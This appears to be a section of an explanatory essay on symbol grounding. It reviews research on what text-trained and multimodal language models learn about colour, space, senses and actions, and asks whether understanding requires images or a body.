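Helen Keller, the American writer, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months and later learned English well enough to write books. She learned her first words through touch. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under a water pump and spelled *water* into the other, connecting the word directly to the thing. Keller's case therefore doesn't show that a person can learn a language from little more than words.

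Unlike a text-only model, Keller also had 19 months of sight and hearing before her illness, and she had invented dozens of gestures to communicate with her family before Sullivan arrived.

Keller's later reading is more relevant, because she read about many things she could never see or hear and wrote about them sensibly. But like the girl who learns what an okapi is from a chatbot, she already knew many other words from experience. Her case is good evidence that people can learn a language without sight or hearing. To show that text alone is enough, we would need someone like Izzy, the imaginary man who has known nothing but a screen of text since birth.

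### Colours and maps inside text-trained models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between text-trained models' vectors for colour words with the distances between the colours themselves in CIELAB. CIELAB is a colour space designed so that colours that look more different are further apart. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and warm colours matched better on average than cool ones.

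A model can learn from text alone that *red* is closer to *orange* than to *blue*. Blind adults also have this knowledge of how colours are related. It doesn't include knowing which of two cups is red.

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and dates. They gave text-only models from Meta's Llama 2 family the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and recorded the models' internal states. Then they trained linear probes, which predict a quantity by multiplying each number in the internal state by a weight and adding up the results:

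predicted latitude = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the model's state. The researchers fitted the weights and the constant *b* using places whose latitude they knew, then tested the probe on other places. Its predictions produced a recognisable map of the world, and similar probes could estimate dates.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The probe could also supply some of the information itself. If a model's state shows only that a town is in Italy, the probe can still estimate the town's latitude quite well by giving every Italian town a value of about 43 degrees, so a good estimate doesn't show that the model has a map.

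Researchers can answer part of this objection by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its output changes to match, as they did with the Othello board and with Claude's planned rhymes. A probe that merely predicts latitude well is much weaker evidence. It shows that text contains enough information to place a city on a map, and that training preserves some of it.

### Where models agree with people, and where they don't

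Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered far more of the vocabulary in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions and compared the answers with ratings that thousands of people had already given. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, weren't directly about the senses or the body. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, for example how much they experience a flower by smell. The other five were about actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or the foot.

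GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each dimension, the researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Dimensions | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
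|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or actions (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of people on every question about the senses or actions. But all four models agreed with individual people about how pleasant a word is more than people agreed with each other, probably because a model's answer tends to be close to the average opinion, while each person has a few unusual opinions.

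The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers took into account how concrete each word was, so the difference doesn't seem to come from abstract words being easier. They suggest that models may have done especially badly on actions because people write less about how they move, or because this knowledge depends more on having a body. More text about movement should help in the first case, but might not in the second.

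The ratings measure how well a model can predict what people would say, which is only part of knowing about smell or touch. A model could also have learned more than its ratings suggest if it used the scale badly. The words appeared without context, so a rater had to guess whether *bat* meant the animal or the club. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this by collecting ratings for ambiguous English words in context.

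### What the 2026 studies change

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, show that a model's sensory ratings of words can move much closer to people's without the model gaining any new senses. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572. For ratings of how much people experience things by touch, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83. For taste, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because people gave most of the words very low taste ratings, which left the model little to learn from.

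The researchers also used all the dimensions at once to calculate how similar the words were to each other, first from the model's ratings and then from people's. Agreement between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When the model was trained on Dutch ratings instead, agreement on English words rose to 0.58. Agreement about actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

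This may have happened because the model had already learned much of what it needed from its earlier training, and mainly learned from the ratings how to use the scale. Or the ratings may have supplied information it lacked. The model improved on actions that the Dutch ratings didn't cover, which fits the first explanation better but isn't conclusive, because people often handle the things they touch. Either way, a rating is a number somebody wrote down, so the low scores don't mark a fixed limit on what a model can learn from written data.

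The improvement was narrow, however. Training the model on questions and answers about the senses, instead of on ratings, hardly improved its ratings. A person who learned what velvet feels like would probably do better at both the questions and the ratings.

GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, but before the extra training, its ratings of how much people experience things by *sight* had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings, the worst of any dimension. Image training evidently doesn't guarantee good answers to questions about vision.

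A model may give the right rating without coming up with the same things that people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked what properties, situations or associations each noun brought to mind. For *art*, a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, social situations and associations with other words, and measured whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer to the same nouns.

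The models' answers mostly didn't match people's. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

The 293 nouns were English translations from a study of German words, which may have lowered the models' scores a little. But a second experiment with different words gave almost the same result. The best model reached 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

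When the same models rated 751 nouns on qualities such as emotion, colour and touch, the best one scored 0.76, close to the human score of 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues then found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma models that were associated with some of these qualities. When they strengthened a pattern, the model mentioned more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore contained information that could affect what they wrote, but they didn't normally use it as people do.

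Leading models that learn from images as well as text, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, showed the same gap, so a lack of images can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is later training. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a helpful answer to "What is justice?" is more likely to mention laws than someone's personal experience of unfairness.

### What images add

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing whether grounding matters by comparing the concepts of a text-only model with those of a grounded one. If there are no measurable differences, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. If the concepts do differ, researchers can ask which model is more like people. It is hard, though, to find two models that differ only in their grounding.

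Xu and colleagues had to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which differ in much more than whether they were trained on images, so they checked whether GPT-4 had improved most where images should help. GPT-4 improved more on dimensions where people's ratings correlated more strongly with their ratings for vision, and this relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because people can often see what a surface would feel like. For Gemini and PaLM, the same relationship explained only 26%.

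A general improvement should have helped with taste as much as with sight, so the pattern suggests that images helped. But some dimensions that have little to do with vision had little room to improve. For example, GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant words are already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings. This limited room for improvement could explain part of the pattern.

Trott describes a 2018 experiment that avoided this problem by using both text and pictures in a single model to predict which words people find similar. The model did best when it relied mostly on pictures for concrete words and mostly on text for abstract ones.

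Research on colour shows how hard it can be to tell what a commercial model learned from. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helped only one of the objects do its job. Everyone estimated more colours for objects like the fairy-tale book. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's.

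Within pairs, GPT-4 agreed with blind people about how many more colours the fairy-tale book would have (0.60), but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). This would be striking if GPT-4 had learned only from text, but researchers disagree about whether it had. Hauptman and colleagues say it had, while Xu and colleagues count it among the models that also learned from images. The version in the colour study accepted only text as input, but it could still have learned from images.

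Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's associations between concepts and 71 colours closely matched people's. They treat GPT-4 as a model of both text and images, so the result doesn't show how much of this success came from text.

Models that take images as input don't always use them. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models with images and text that disagreed, and many of the answers copied the text. They found the opposite problem in a robot-control model trained in scenes where the arrangement of objects always showed which task came next, which made the spoken or written instruction unnecessary. When they changed the instruction, the robot carried it out in none of the trials. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, the same design succeeded in 97% of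 trials.

A second family of robot models followed the changed instruction 28% of the time, so the problem depends partly on how developers train the robot. But a model learns to use any source of information, including images, only if that source improves its predictions during training, and captions or questions often reveal most of what a picture shows.

### How a model ties a word to its surroundings

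Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about commercial models by training small ones themselves. For *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues trained models on CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children. Its transcripts include notes about what was happening, such as a dog barking or a child running to a toy box.

The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The *horse* in a note and the *horse* that somebody says therefore had different entry numbers, and the model had to learn for itself that they belonged together. They then measured how much a matching note helped the model predict the spoken word:

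gain = log [ P(spoken *horse* | *horse* in the note) / P(spoken *horse* | another noun in the note) ]

Suppose a note says that a child painted a picture of a horse, and the child then says "my favourite animal is the". If the model gives *horse* a probability of 6%, but 1% when the note mentions a boat instead, the gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, 6, or about 1.8. The researchers averaged this gain over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

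The gain grew steadily as transformers learned to predict the next token, although they weren't explicitly trained to connect the two kinds of token. It barely grew in an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses all earlier input into a single running summary. Early in training, the transformers did best on words whose two tokens often appeared in the same stretch of text. This link later weakened while the gain kept growing, so the models were probably doing more than memorizing frequent pairs.

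The researchers traced the connection to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the place where it predicts the next one. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the *horse* in the note to the point just before the spoken *horse*. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model's average penalty for the right word rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which means the word's typical probability fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of other heads made no real difference. The experiment therefore shows that the model used what the researchers had found, which a probe that reads latitudes from a model's internal state does not show.

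But in the text-only version, the "environment" consisted of notes people had written. A person looked at the horse and typed *horse*, and the model learned to connect that word with another one. Someone could similarly learn that *Pferd* in a German list goes with *horse* in an English one without finding out what either word means. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can be viewed as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other.

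They then replaced the notes with photographs. A separate network trained only on images converted each photograph into vectors, and the language model learned from conversations about the pictures. To create mismatches, they used software to paint over the object in question. The gain was smaller but followed the same course, and switching off the relevant heads again hurt the model's predictions much more than switching off other heads.

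Wu, Ma and colleagues say that their method follows Harnad, who wanted symbols to be causally connected to things in the world. The heads causally connect one part of the model's input to its output, all inside the model. Harnad also wanted a causal connection between the horse and the learner. The photographs provide one, but the notes do so only through the person who wrote them. The text-only experiment therefore shows how a model uses a description of its surroundings, but not that it has any surroundings beyond the description.

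### Does a model need a body?

Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, doubt that adding images is enough. They think a model would need continuous sensory input, goals, and the ability to keep learning in real environments. Their main concern is the order in which models learn. Children build complicated concepts on simpler ones, but developers often train models on huge datasets in random order. Farkaš and colleagues argue that this prevents a model from building deep, grounded knowledge.

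The experiments with CHILDES are weak evidence against the claim by Farkaš and colleagues that deep understanding depends on learning simple material first. Wu, Ma and colleagues shuffled their training data, and their models still learned to connect spoken words with notes about the scene. But connecting 100 nouns with notes is much less than deep understanding, so the claim may still be right for harder concepts. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same data, giving only one of them the simplest material first.

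Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a model needs something outside its symbols to give them meaning, but doesn't need a body. They define intelligence as four abilities: pursuing goals, predicting, understanding causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models already predict text so well. The other three need an environment that responds consistently to what a system does, but that environment could be entirely digital.

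In one thought experiment, a language model has to earn money on the internet. It might sell corrections to computer code, compare how much each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. Its successes and failures would depend on facts about the world, even though it had no arms or legs.

This argument depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan accept that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but they don't count it as part of intelligence. Someone who did would reach the opposite conclusion from the same premises. They also expect that AI will probably become intelligent first through a body, because building a rich enough digital world is so hard.

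It is more useful to ask about particular words. A text-only model that works on a computer can delete a file, try to open it, and get an error message, so it has about as much contact with files as anyone does, and a body wouldn't add much. But nothing it does on the computer will show it what *slippery* means. Farkaš and colleagues seem right about words like *slippery*, and Ma and Narayanan seem right about words like *file*.

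Experiments in which models control robots don't settle what text alone can teach. The model that followed its instructions in 97% of Xie and Alanwar's trials also received images of the scene, so its success may have depended on what it had learned from images. A robot's failures wouldn't show that text is inadequate either, since a model might choose the right action and still control the robot's movements badly. A fairer test would have a text-only model control a robot, with its joint positions given as numbers. But once the model could move an arm and read the resulting position, it would have information beyond the text that people had written.
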